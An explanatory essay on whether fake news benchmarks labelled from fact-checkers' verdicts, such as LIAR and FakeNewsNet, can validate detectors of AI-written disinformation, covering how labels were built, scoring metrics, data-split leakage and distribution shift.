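# Can fact-checker-labelled fake news benchmarks validate detectors of AI-generated disinformation?

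## The question and the terms it needs

Fake news detection is the automatic sorting of articles, posts or claims into true and false. Researchers compare detectors by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled items. In the best-known benchmarks, the labels are based on the verdicts of fact-checkers, organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States whose journalists investigate claims and publish their findings. Most of the items come from human writers and date from before 2022. Language models can now write false news stories on request, and it is unclear how well a score on the older items predicts a detector's ability to catch these stories.

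### From a score to a use

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested thirteen detectors on the PolitiFact articles in FakeNewsNet, a collection that sorts news articles into real and fake on the strength of fact-checkers' verdicts. One of the thirteen was RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained further on articles from the same collection. It reached an F1 score of 87.40 out of 100. (F1 combines how many fakes a detector catches with how often its flags are right; the arithmetic comes further down.)

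Suppose that figure leads a social media platform to install the detector as a filter for AI-written falsehoods. People do reason this way. Keele University's *AI-powered tool developed by Keele scientists can detect fake news* goes from 99% accuracy to "a vital resource in combatting online misinformation" in one sentence. *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes models that learn from fact-checked claims and presents AI as useful even against fake news that AI produced.

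Wu and colleagues also ran a test closer to the platform's situation. They had a language model rewrite the fake test articles in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and kept the original labels. RoBERTa's F1 fell by 11.23 points, to about 76. DualEmo, a detector that uses sentiment, scored highest of the thirteen on the original articles but came sixth on the rewritten ones. So even a platform that used the benchmark only to pick the best detector would have chosen badly.

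The test was deliberately adversarial. Few people ask a language model to turn true stories into tabloid copy, and the fake stories were human inventions rewritten in a different style. The result shows that a good score can fail to carry over, but not how far it would drop on ordinary machine-written posts.

The 87.40 score justifies the purchase only if three conditions hold. The verdicts behind the labels must identify the content the platform wants to remove. The detector must do about as well on next month's stories as on the test articles. Whatever separates fake from real in human-written articles must also separate them in machine-written ones, and must continue to do so as language models change.

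### Veracity, authorship and intent

Veracity is whether what a text says is true. Authorship is whether a person or a language model wrote it. Intent is whether whoever spread it meant to deceive. Strictly, disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information "regardless of intent".

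Veracity, authorship and intent can vary independently. In *CrisisFake*, a study of social media posts about disasters, Zhou and Zhan (2026) point out that a person can post a false rumour, that an AI system can accurately restate an official warning, and that a genuine victim may use a language model to correct the grammar of a message. Intent is harder to determine than veracity or authorship because it is not in the text. A propagandist and a worried neighbour can post the same false sentence, and a fact-checker will give it the same verdict both times. A benchmark labelled with such verdicts can therefore, at best, validate a detector of falsehood, because identifying disinformation also requires evidence about the sender.

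Working definitions in the field often blur these distinctions. One language-model prompt in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) defines fake news as "purposefully crafted, sensational, emotionally charged, misleading or totally fabricated" information. This combines intent, style and falsity in one label, and leaves unclear how the model should classify a true story told in a sensational tone. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, define fake news by how it is produced, as news-like text from a language model instructed to fabricate or distort. According to Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, most earlier research on machine-generated fake news counted all machine text as fake. They grant that this was arguably reasonable while malicious actors were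 the main users of text generators, but it stopped being reasonable once reputable news agencies began to draft and edit with them.

Su, Cardie and Nakov divide news into four classes instead. The table illustrates them with the example of a flood in which a county closes a bridge that is still standing.

| | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | A resident posts that the county has closed the bridge. | A resident posts that the bridge has collapsed. |
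| Machine-written | A language model turns the county's notice into a short, accurate post. | A language model writes a news report of the collapse, with quotes from an engineer who does not exist. |

Actual texts do not always fit one cell. People edit machine drafts and use machines to polish their own. A text can also mix true and false claims. Wang and colleagues argue that the most consequential AI-generated fake news puts a few strategic inaccuracies into an otherwise accurate story.

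### Three kinds of detector

A style-based detector predicts "fake" from the wording of a text alone. According to Gavi, developers usually give a model claims that fact-checkers have already rated. The model picks out features that go with the false ones (too many capital letters, exclamation points, emotional language) and uses them to sort new claims. RoBERTa in the opening case is also a style-based detector, although nobody can neatly list the features it uses.

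A claim-checking detector judges what the text asserts, using either knowledge that a language model learned in training or documents that the system retrieves. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, make much the same distinction between content-based and knowledge-based detection. A chatbot that judges an article without searching is hard to classify, because its verdict may rest on stored facts or on the article's tone, and a reader cannot tell which from the verdict alone.

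An authorship detector predicts whether a machine wrote a text, regardless of whether the text is true. Some detectors are classifiers that learn from examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable the words are to a language model. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used Pangram, a commercial product that labels each text AI, Human or Mixed and scores the degree of AI assistance from 0 to 1. The study excluded texts shorter than 70 tokens (words or pieces of words) and treated the output as an estimate subject to error. Even without errors, the output would not have shown whether a campaign email was true.

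An authorship detector can fail as a truth detector even if it identifies authorship perfectly. Suppose a moderator has 100 posts, 25 from each of the four classes, and removes every post that a perfect authorship detector labels as machine-written. The moderator will remove all 25 machine-written real posts and let through all 25 human-written fakes, so the accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. Zhou and Zhan warn that in disasters such a rule could suppress legitimate reports from people who had a machine's help. Some tools check authorship and truth separately. The *Tools* page of TrueMedia, a platform at Georgetown University, lists one check for whether AI generated an image or a recording and another for whether a text is true.

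### What "the generators have changed" means

The classic benchmarks LIAR, a set of short political claims rated by PolitiFact, and FakeNewsNet contain only human-written text. Moving from these benchmarks to machine-written text changes the kind of writer.

Machine-generated articles were added to the benchmarks later, mostly using models of the GPT-3.5 era. For GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++, which extend FakeNewsNet, Su, Zhuo and colleagues generated the fake articles with ChatGPT in 2023, partly because an adversary could use it for free. Moving from those articles to the output of 2025 and 2026 models changes the generator, but both sets of text are machine-written. A detector might still work when the writer changes from human to machine but fail when the generator changes to a newer model, or the reverse, so evidence about one change cannot replace evidence about the other.

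One of the more recent test sets is MANYFAKE, which Wang and colleagues built from claims on the fact-checking site Snopes. It contains 6,798 fake articles. An August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini wrote most of the first drafts, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those that imitate an existing article, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised the drafts, so a single article can come from two models. By December 2026, that version of GPT-5-mini was sixteen months old. Newer chatbots still produce this kind of text. Sood (2026), in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, reports an investigation in which the biggest chatbots could generate convincing fake articles, ChatGPT most easily.

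### What the scores measure

Another example has 100 posts, 20 fake and 80 real. A detector flags 16 posts, 12 of them fake and 4 real.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all posts that the detector gets right | (12 + 76) / 100 = 88% |
| Recall | share of the fakes that it catches | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| False positive rate | share of the real posts that it wrongly flags | 4 / 80 = 5% |
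| Precision | share of its flags that are right | 12 / 16 = 75% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67 |

An accuracy of 88% on these posts is only eight points better than the 80% a program would get by flagging nothing. In published results, too, detectors have high overall accuracy but do worse on the fake items. In *FactGuard* (2025), the language model BERT has an accuracy of 0.862 on GossipCop, the celebrity-news part of FakeNewsNet, but an F1 of only 0.615 on the fake class. *Effectiveness of Large Multimodal Models in Detecting Disinformation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was 81% accurate on PolitiFact items but caught 64% of the fakes.

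Journalists get this wrong, understandably. 刘 (2026), in *测试中AI系统判断真假新闻准确率较高*, a Chinese news report on a detector from India with more than 98% accuracy on two datasets, explains the figure as one or two missed fakes in every 100 news items. What it actually implies is at most two errors of either sort per 100 items. If only 20 of the 100 are fake and both errors are misses, the detector has overlooked a tenth of the fakes. (The developers' next step, 刘 adds, is to test it on real social media content.)

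All the measures in the table depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each post a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be for the post to be flagged. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one fake and one real post, in which the fake has the higher score. The 20 fakes and 80 real posts make 1,600 pairs, so if the fake scores higher in 1,360 of them, AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

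For a platform that can tolerate very few wrong flags, recall at a fixed false positive rate is more relevant. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags, say, 1% of the real posts, then measures the share of fakes it catches. Zhou and Zhan report both measures for detecting machine-written text, rather than falsehood, in disaster posts. AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517 across fourteen detector configurations, and the best recall at a low false positive rate was 3.6%.

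Precision also depends on the proportion of posts that are fake. If the same detector, with 60% recall and a 5% false positive rate, is run on 10,000 posts of which only one in 100 is fake, it catches 60 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 real posts. Its precision drops from 75% to about 11%.

### The inference in four premises

The platform's reasoning, from a good benchmark score to a good filter for AI-written falsehoods, needs these premises:

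1. The label marks the property that the detector should find.
2. The held-out score, meaning the score on items that the developers kept out of training, predicts the score on new items.
3. What separates true from false in human writing also does so in machine writing.
4. What holds for one generator holds for its successors.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, states premise 2 precisely. Let *R*<sub>dep</sub>(*f*) be the probability that detector *f* mislabels an item from the stream it will meet in use, and *R*<sub>bench</sub>(*f*) the probability that it mislabels an item from the benchmark's distribution. A held-out score estimates *R*<sub>bench</sub>, but the platform cares about *R*<sub>dep</sub>. Barring coincidence, the two agree only if the benchmark items and the items in use come from roughly the same distribution. Any difference between those distributions is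 a distribution shift.

Premises 3 and 4 describe two more distribution shifts, so they could be treated as part of premise 2. Keeping them separate is useful because different experiments test them. New human-written stories about new events test premise 2 but not the other two, and a detector could pass that test and still fail on machine-written articles. If one of the premises is false, the score still correctly describes performance on the benchmark, and the detector may work in practice, but the score is no longer a reason to think it does.

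How much each premise matters depends on the detector. The inference needs all four for a style-based detector. For an authorship detector, it fails at premise 1, at least on the classic benchmarks, because their labels concern truth and humans wrote every item.

Claim-checking detectors depend less on premises 3 and 4. The claim that the bridge collapsed is false whether a person or a model writes it, though it may be harder to find when it is the one false detail in a fluent article. Validating these detectors requires premises 1 and 2, and also that the test measures checking rather than recall of known verdicts. Fact-checkers publish their verdicts on the open web, so a language model may have seen the test items and their verdicts in its training data (contamination), and a system with web search may retrieve the fact-checker's article. Either system can then get the label right without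 checking anything, which won't work for a rumour that started this morning because no verdict has been published yet.

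## What a fact-checker's label records

Premise 1 requires the label to mark the property that the detector should find. PolitiFact publishes a verdict with the speaker's name, links to sources and a long explanation. A dataset row keeps the text, a label of one or two words and perhaps a few details about the speaker. The main datasets convert verdicts into rows in quite different ways, and some include texts that no fact-checker ever saw.

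| Dataset | Published | Size | What somebody judged | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 2017 | 12,836 statements | each statement | six truth ratings |
| FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact part | 2018 | 1,056 articles | the claim behind each article | fake, real |
| FakeNewsNet, GossipCop part | 2018 | 22,140 articles | the story behind each fake article | fake, real |
| Twitter15 | 2017 | 1,490 tweets | the event | non-rumour, true, false, unverified |
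| Twitter16 | 2017 | 818 tweets | the event | non-rumour, true, false, unverified |
| Weibo | 2016 | 4,664 posts | the rumours only | rumour, non-rumour |
| PHEME | 2016 | 5,802 tweets | each tweet | rumour, non-rumour |

### LIAR: a verdict on the statement itself

Of the benchmarks, LIAR takes its labels most directly from fact-checkers. For *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) downloaded short statements from PolitiFact, mostly from 2007 to 2016, along with the rating a PolitiFact editor had given each one: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true or true. The statements average 18 tokens and come from press releases, interviews, debates, campaign speeches, tweets and Facebook posts.

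One entry in LIAR began as a story that newly elected Republican senators had signed a pledge to abolish the food stamp programme. More than 115,000 social media users shared it. PolitiFact traced it to a website that described itself, not very prominently, as satire, and rated the claim "pants on fire". LIAR records the headline as the statement, "Facebook posts" as the speaker, and the rating as the label. The label is accurate about veracity, since the senators had signed no such pledge. But it doesn't distinguish the writer, who meant the story as a joke, from the people who shared it, some of whom presumably believed it.

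Some labels in LIAR began as PolitiFact ratings of whether a politician had changed position, not of whether a statement was true. Wang merged "full flop" into false, "half flip" into half true and "no flip" into true. A senator who openly changed their mind about a tariff can therefore appear in LIAR as someone who said something false. Wang doesn't report how many rows were relabelled this way.

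Most people who use LIAR reduce its six ratings to fewer, and there is no agreed way to do it. *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning* (2024) uses three classes, with 1,047 pants-on-fire statements, 2,507 false ones and 9,237 "true" ones. No single rating in LIAR covers more than 2,638 statements, so true, mostly true and half true cannot add up to more than 7,914, and the "true" class must include statements that PolitiFact called barely true. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 datasets, counts mostly true as true and mostly false as false, and puts partly true claims in a separate "mixed" class. PolitiFact has since renamed "barely true" as "mostly false", so a detector that calls a barely true statement false would be wrong under the first scheme and right under the second.

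PolitiFact's editor knew who was speaking, when, and about what, but the dataset row leaves some of this out. Thibault and colleagues asked eight experts to judge whether each of 1,230 examples from 29 claim datasets could be checked from its text alone, only with a web search, or not at all. Every expert found that at least half of the claims could not be checked without a search. In one example from the review, a claim reports that "the senator" said the earth is flat, without identifying the senator. LIAR, PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 all missed the review's fairly generous standard that three quarters of the items should be checkable with a search engine. For the items that fail, the label may well be correct, but the row no longer contains the context needed to verify it. A detector that classifies these items correctly is relying either on previous exposure to the verdict or on something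 other than the truth of the claim.

### FakeNewsNet: from a verdict to an article to a tweet

For *FakeNewsNet*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) set out to collect whole articles and the tweets that shared them. For political news, they used PolitiFact's collection of fake news stories and its "True" rulings. PolitiFact gives the web address of the page it checked, so a program could usually fetch the article directly. If the page had disappeared, the program looked for an archived copy, or searched Google and took the article that seemed most closely related. This produced 432 fake and 624 real articles.

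Celebrity news was harder to collect. GossipCop, a website that checked entertainment stories, scored them from 0 (fake) to 10 (real) but did not link to the originals, so the program had to find them by their headlines. One GossipCop headline read "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report". Searching for those words would tend to find the correction rather than the false story, so the program removed the negative words and searched for "Jennifer Aniston Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring". If GossipCop had scored the story below 5, the program added the article it found to the dataset as fake. It then searched Twitter using the headline and attached the tweets it found to the article. The GossipCop data labelled fake contains 5,323 articles and about 520,000 tweets that posted them.

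When a tweet about the ring enters the collection, a journalist has checked the story, but nobody has confirmed that the article tells that story or that the tweet endorses it. A tweet mocking the headline would go in the same category as one from someone who believed it.

The search step sometimes goes wrong. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) describe a FakeNewsNet article about celebrities' reactions to the 2017 truck attack in New York. It is labelled "unreliable", although it reproduces the celebrities' tweets as evidence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the search returned the wrong article. They found only a few such mismatches and did not estimate how common they are, so these cases justify caution about individual rows but not discarding the dataset.

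### Twitter15 and Twitter16: one verdict for a whole event

*Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) introduced the Twitter15 and Twitter16 datasets, which label tweets by event rather than individually. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take an event that a fact-checking site has covered, search Twitter for keywords from the claim, keep the influential tweets and give each one the verdict on the event. In Twitter15, 298 events supplied labels for 1,490 tweets.

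Wu and Hooi follow one tweet through this procedure. The fact-checking site Snopes had marked a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 as false because the image was fabricated. The search keywords included "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo", which someone posting a real photograph of the disaster would also use. The search returned a tweet that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph. The tweet went into Twitter15 with the label "False" because it belonged to the same "event" as the fabricated image, so a detector that recognised the photograph as genuine would be marked wrong.

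This is a single case, and Wu and Hooi do not say how many others there are. But the cause is general, because keywords identify a topic, and people say both true and false things about the same topic. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker, which did happen, and all 80 of its tweets are labelled "True". *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) reproduces a tweet about the crash from the same dataset. Its writer mourns the driver who died with Walker and complains that nobody cares because the driver was not famous. It is hard to say what it would mean for a fact-checker to rate that tweet true.

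### When "rumour" does not mean "false"

Mu and colleagues print the tweet about the driver with the label "Rumor". A true story can carry that label, because in this line of research a rumour is often a claim that nobody had confirmed when people were spreading it. The label becomes harder to interpret when researchers reduce the four classes to two. The two-class version of Twitter15 used by Mu and colleagues has 372 rumours and 370 non-rumours. In the original dataset, Wu and Hooi count 372 true rumours, 370 false rumours and 374 tweets in a separate class called "non-rumour". The matching numbers, together with the Paul Walker tweet, suggest that "rumour" in the two-class version means a true story and "non-rumour" a false one. If so, a high score for detecting "rumours" in this version is evidence of skill at flagging true stories, not false ones.

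PHEME avoids the mistake made with the MH17 tweet, because its annotators judged tweets one at a time. According to *Sentimental LIAR* (2020), they were journalists who followed nine news events as they happened, including the unrest in Ferguson and the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting. But PHEME's main division is also between rumours (1,972 tweets) and non-rumours (3,830), not between false and true. Wu and Hooi's balanced sample of 973 PHEME tweets contains 241 false rumours, 244 true rumours, 243 unverified rumours and 245 non-rumours. One of the non-rumours is just the words "happening now in #ferguson" and a link. A detector that separates PHEME's two main classes perfectly therefore identifies unconfirmed news. This is useful during a disaster, but a platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would delete many accurate early reports.

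The Weibo dataset contains 2,313 rumours, all posts that the Chinese platform's own debunking service had exposed, so the verdicts come from the platform and not from an independent fact-checking organisation. A typical rumour warns people to drink from cans only through a straw, claiming that a woman who didn't died from bacteria on the lid. *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the paper by Ma, Gao and colleagues that introduced the dataset, classifies whole events using the doubts and objections that other users post over time. Later work that gives a detector only the wording of the original post uses the same labels for a different task.

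### Where the "real" items come from

Fact-checkers mostly write about false stories. Shu and colleagues observed that almost 90% of the stories on GossipCop scored below 5, since the site aimed to expose false ones. Dataset builders are therefore short of true items and usually get them from other sources.

For the GossipCop part of FakeNewsNet, Shu and colleagues collected articles from the entertainment site E! Online and counted every one as real, without a fact-checker rating any of them. These 16,817 articles make up about 96% of all the "real" articles in FakeNewsNet. The 2,351 non-rumours in the Weibo dataset come from Chinese media. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine tweets from several earlier collections with news from verified media accounts, and Wu and Hooi found that every tweet from one of those collections is labelled "True".

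In these datasets, "real" also means "from E! Online" or "from the Chinese press", so a detector can learn to recognise the outlet. This matters more than outright labelling errors, which may be few, since most of what E! Online publishes about award shows is probably accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained a very simple model on FakeNewsNet's headlines, using only which words occur in them. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer", while those that counted most towards "reliable" included "season" and "awards". Words like "jennifer" and "awards" have no stable connection with truth, yet the model was right about 78% of the time. A much larger language model that was also given the articles was right 81% of the time.

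Dates can work in the same way. In Twitter16 and Weibo, Mu and colleagues found no overlap in time between the rumours and the non-rumours, so the date of a post is enough to give its class away. (How far such shortcuts inflate scores is a matter for the next section.)

A reader can reasonably trust Reuters over an unknown website, because an outlet's reputation is good evidence of truth. But the reader knows that the article is from Reuters, whereas a style-based detector measures only whether it sounds like Reuters. Language models are good at imitating a chosen outlet's style, as Wu, Guo and Hooi showed with their rewriting test. A label that partly records house style is therefore close to the worst kind for training a detector of machine-written falsehoods.

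### What fact-checkers select and how far they agree

Even when a journalist did check an item, they first had to choose it. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the British charity produced more than 750 fact checks and related pieces that year, or about two a day. Its staff look for claims each morning in the news, on social media and in the record of parliamentary debates. The claims they check are a tiny fraction of what people post, and not a random sample. Fact-checkers pick claims that are prominent, specific and seem doubtful enough to be worth checking. In LIAR, 5,687 statements come from Republicans and 4,150 from Democrats. The difference could reflect who said more dubious things, who was more in the news or whom the editors preferred to check, and the dataset offers no way to separate these explanations.

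This kind of selection limits a benchmark's false items to falsehoods that journalists noticed, although it doesn't make any single verdict wrong. A fabricated story that reached 300 people in a local group, or a machine-written article on a site with no readers, will rarely get a verdict, though a platform's filter would process both.

Wang reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 between PolitiFact's conclusions and those of a check on a random sample of its reports. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. Whoever did the checking could read PolitiFact's argument and evidence before agreeing or disagreeing, so the high figure shows that the reports are convincing. A second organisation rating the same claims from scratch would probably arrive at the same one of six ratings less often.

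Fact-checkers' disagreements may mostly be about neighbouring ratings. Two fact-checkers might well differ over whether a claim about health insurance premiums is half true or barely true, but they are unlikely to differ over a pledge that no senator signed. If so, a two-class dataset that uses only the ends of the scale should have reliable labels even if the full scale does not. The PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet comes close to this. Its two classes are stories that PolitiFact tagged as fake news and claims that it ruled "True".

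The reply seems sound, but a benchmark made of clear cases can validate a detector only for clear cases. The mostly accurate articles that worry Wang and colleagues are not clear cases. A fact-checker who rated such an article as a whole, rather than only its planted claim, might well choose a rating from the middle of the scale. Fact-checkers probably agree least on those ratings, and a two-class benchmark either leaves them out or assigns them to a class by convention.

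### Authorship and intent

None of the six datasets records whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Nobody needed that information when researchers collected the data. If someone added posts from the flooded county to such a dataset today, the accurate post that a language model wrote from the county's notice would get the label "true", and an authorship detector that correctly flagged it as machine-written would be marked wrong.

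Next, a resident writes a post saying that the bridge has collapsed. It is in capitals and full of spelling mistakes, so the resident asks a chatbot to tidy it up before publishing it. The claim is false in both versions, so both are correctly labelled "fake". But the chatbot changes the wording, including the capitals and exclamation marks that a style-based detector may have relied on. An authorship detector might flag the edited version as AI-generated or classify it as mixed. It is doubtful that this version counts as AI-generated, because a person came up with the claim, or as disinformation, because that person may well have believed it. The label doesn't record who came up with the claim or whether they believed it.

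A rival of the mayor might post that the bridge is closed and that the mayor's brother owns the ferry. Both statements are true, but together they falsely suggest that the mayor closed the bridge to make money for the family. PolitiFact's "half true" rating fits this post, because it covers statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. PolitiFact's middle ratings are the closest these datasets come to recording deception that uses true facts. These ratings are lost when the data is reduced to two classes, and whether "half true" becomes true or false depends on who prepares the data.

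Genuine but misleading material is common enough to matter. LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) describes 402 pieces of visual election misinformation from four countries. In the United Kingdom, France and Belgium, other forms, such as cropped, edited or mislabelled pictures and videos, outnumbered AI-generated ones. AI content made up the majority only in the United States.

Researchers define fake news partly by intent, but their labels don't record it. Shu and colleagues define it as false information that people spread deliberately to deceive, yet no step in building FakeNewsNet establishes intent. The program checks a score, finds an article and collects tweets. Zhou and colleagues, working with the same data, avoided the word "fake" because they could not identify authors' intent, and their usage is more accurate. Premise 1 is therefore reasonably safe if the property is the falsity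 of a specific claim and the dataset is either LIAR with its clear ratings or the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet. It is weaker for tweets that inherited a label from an event. If the property is disinformation in the strict sense, or machine authorship, the premise is false for all six datasets.

### What fact-checkers find now

The classic datasets consist of text, but the AI-generated material that fact-checkers now work with looks rather different. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October, states that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Full Fact suspected the use of AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it warns that it was not attempting a rigorous count.

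Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, analyses 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, which people across the country saw tens of millions of times. The researchers judged that 94 items (84%) gave a substantively false or misleading understanding and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They also rated possible harm, using a model from an earlier research project, and judged that 46 items (41%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific consequences, such as financial loss from scams or social unrest, while 66 had little or none.

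The report lists AI-generated videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. Only the last of these is text, and it involves chatbots misinforming people who asked them questions, whereas most benchmarks of machine-written fake news are meant to represent propagandists using models to write false news. Even a text detector that performed perfectly on every dataset in the table above could not assess a video with no words, and could assess at most the caption of a manipulated photograph.

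Full Fact's figure of "nearly a quarter" probably undercounts machine-written text, though the verdicts don't show by how much. It covers only what Full Fact chose to check and could recognise as AI, and Full Fact calls the 112 items a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample. Images and videos sometimes carry clear evidence of their origin. In one case, Full Fact detected Google's AI watermark in a video of supposed voters on a street, which also had other signs that it could not be trusted. Often the evidence is weaker. Full Fact wrote that several fakes involving the British prime minister were all likely to have been made with AI, but admitted that it is sometimes hard to be certain how an image or video was created. The origin of text is even harder to establish, because a paragraph pasted into a post seldom carries any mark of how it was made. A fact-checker can also show that a plain-text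 claim is false without asking whether AI wrote it, and usually has no reason to ask.

These checks include information about authorship that the old datasets lack. When Full Fact explains that a video is false because AI generated it, the article records both veracity and authorship, with the grounds for each. A new dataset built from such checks could keep the two as separate labels, along with how sure the fact-checker was. Reducing the article to the word "false", as earlier builders did with PolitiFact's, would discard the finding about authorship.

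### The supply of labels, and whether the old datasets still exist

New labels depend on fact-checking organisations that have become less secure. Meta's fact-checking programme allowed Full Fact to find, review and rate claims on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but by April 2025 Meta was directing users to the resulting articles only outside the United States. Full Fact (2025) warned that fact-checkers around the world were under unprecedented pressure and that many "may not survive". Full Fact's *Artificial intelligence* page says that a company that had been one of its biggest funders for three years, and had helped it build AI tools for fact-checking, has abruptly changed course. If there were fewer fact-checkers, benchmarks would have fewer verdicts on the output of new language models when those verdicts are most needed.

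Some of the old datasets were released as lists of tweet IDs, partly because of Twitter's rules, so anyone who wanted the text had to download it again. Thibault and colleagues excluded datasets that consist only of tweet IDs from their keyword analysis because the claims in them are inaccessible. LIAR, PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 avoid this problem because their texts are in circulation. FakeNewsNet is more affected, since many users have had to collect its contents again.

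*A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection* (2021) tried to collect FakeNewsNet again and obtained 21,485 of its 23,196 items, or about 93%. The paper attributes the loss to Twitter's policy of removing fake news, but its own numbers fit that explanation badly, because 1,666 of the missing items were real news. Only 31 were fake, all from the PolitiFact part, and all 5,323 fake GossipCop items were recovered. Whatever the cause, the loss was not random, and it changed the balance between the classes. Two teams that collect FakeNewsNet in different years will therefore test their detectors on different versions of it, and a difference of a point or two between their results may come from the items that vanished in between.

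## What a held-out score measures

The choice of which items to hold out for testing can change a detector's score by more than 40 points, while items that disappear from a dataset may change it by a point or two. Whether the held-out score predicts the score on new items, as Premise 2 assumes, depends largely on what the test items have in common with the training items.

| Split | How it divides the items | What training and test items can still share |
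|---|---|---|
| Random | by chance | events, sources and dates |
| Event-separated | all items about one event go to the same side | sources |
| Source-separated | all items from one outlet go to the same side | events and dates |
| Chronological | older items for training, newer ones for testing | sources and long-running stories |

Random splits are the default. Mu and colleagues list 20 papers from 2020 to 2022 that used them on Twitter15, Twitter16, PHEME or Weibo. A random split works well when the items are unrelated, but posts about the same event are related.

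### Near-copies and shared events

Suppose three residents post almost the same sentence about the collapsed bridge, and a researcher assigns each post to training with a probability of 80%. If one post ends up in the test set, the chance that the other two do too is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. So 96% of the time, the detector was trained on a labelled near-copy of the test post and can get the answer right by memorizing it. With five such posts, the figure is 99.8%.

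Mu and colleagues counted near-copies in the real benchmarks, defined as posts that differed by only two or three words. Under a random split, 23% of the test posts in Twitter15 had a near-copy in the training data, as did 30% in Twitter16, 16% in PHEME and 14% in Weibo. These figures are well below 96% because most posts have no near-copy anywhere in the dataset. Under a chronological split, the figures were between 2% and 7%.

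BERT correctly classified all 35 near-copies in the Twitter15 test set, but it was also right about 102 of the other 114 posts (89%). Under a chronological split, it was right about only 85 of 148 (57%). Most of this gap probably comes from a looser resemblance between posts about the same event. Wu and Hooi found the words "paul walker" in 78 of the 80 "True" tweets about the actor's death. A detector that has learned to associate the name with the label will classify such tweets correctly even when they aren't copies. Deleting duplicates, the usual precaution, does not prevent this.

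### Experiments that changed only the split

In 2015, Lukasik and colleagues proposed testing on unseen rumours by leaving out one rumour at a time, but Mu and colleagues consider this impractical for datasets with hundreds of events. From 2021 onwards, several groups took detectors that did well under random splits and changed only how they divided the data.

| Dataset and detector | Year | Guessing | Random split | Other split |
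|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELA, RoBERTa | 2021 | 50 | 96.9 | 80.4 (by source) |
| Twitter15, best of eight | 2022 | about 25 | 89.2 | 42.8 (by event) |
| Twitter16, best of eight | 2022 | about 25 | 90.2 | 44.3 (by event) |
| PHEME, best of eight | 2022 | about 25 | 69.2 | 43.4 (by event) |
| Twitter15, BERT | 2023 | about 50 | 87.9 | 52.9 (by date) |
| Twitter16, BERT | 2023 | about 50 | 91.5 | 47.2 (by date) |
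| PHEME, BERT | 2023 | about 50 | 84.8 | 73.7 (by date) |
| Weibo, BERT | 2023 | about 50 | 91.2 | 87.5 (by date) |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 are accuracy percentages. Those for 2023 are macro F1 scores out of 100, where macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

Zhou and colleagues ran the 2021 test on NELA, a collection in which each article inherits its outlet's rating from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. RoBERTa lost more than 16 points on articles from outlets it had not seen. The 80.4% is an average over five source-separated splits, and individual results ranged from below 60% to above 90%, so a single such score depends heavily on which outlets are in the test set. RoBERTa did better on outlets that resembled training outlets with the same label.

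Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that they no longer reflected reliability, and went back to a random split. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%, which was only possible by recognising the outlets. It could therefore have reached nearly all of its original 96.9% in the same way, and the drop on unseen outlets suggests that it did so at least in part. Dates mattered much less. RoBERTa trained on articles from 2018 showed no clear decline over time when tested on each month of 2019.

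They did not repeat these tests on FakeNewsNet. A source-separated split is impossible for its GossipCop part, because every "real" article comes from E! Online and one outlet cannot be in both the training and test sets. They did show that, on FakeNewsNet, a model using only the words in headlines scores within three points of a much larger one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 75% of the articles in the full dataset are real, so the headline model's 78% may not be far above what a program would get by labelling every article real.

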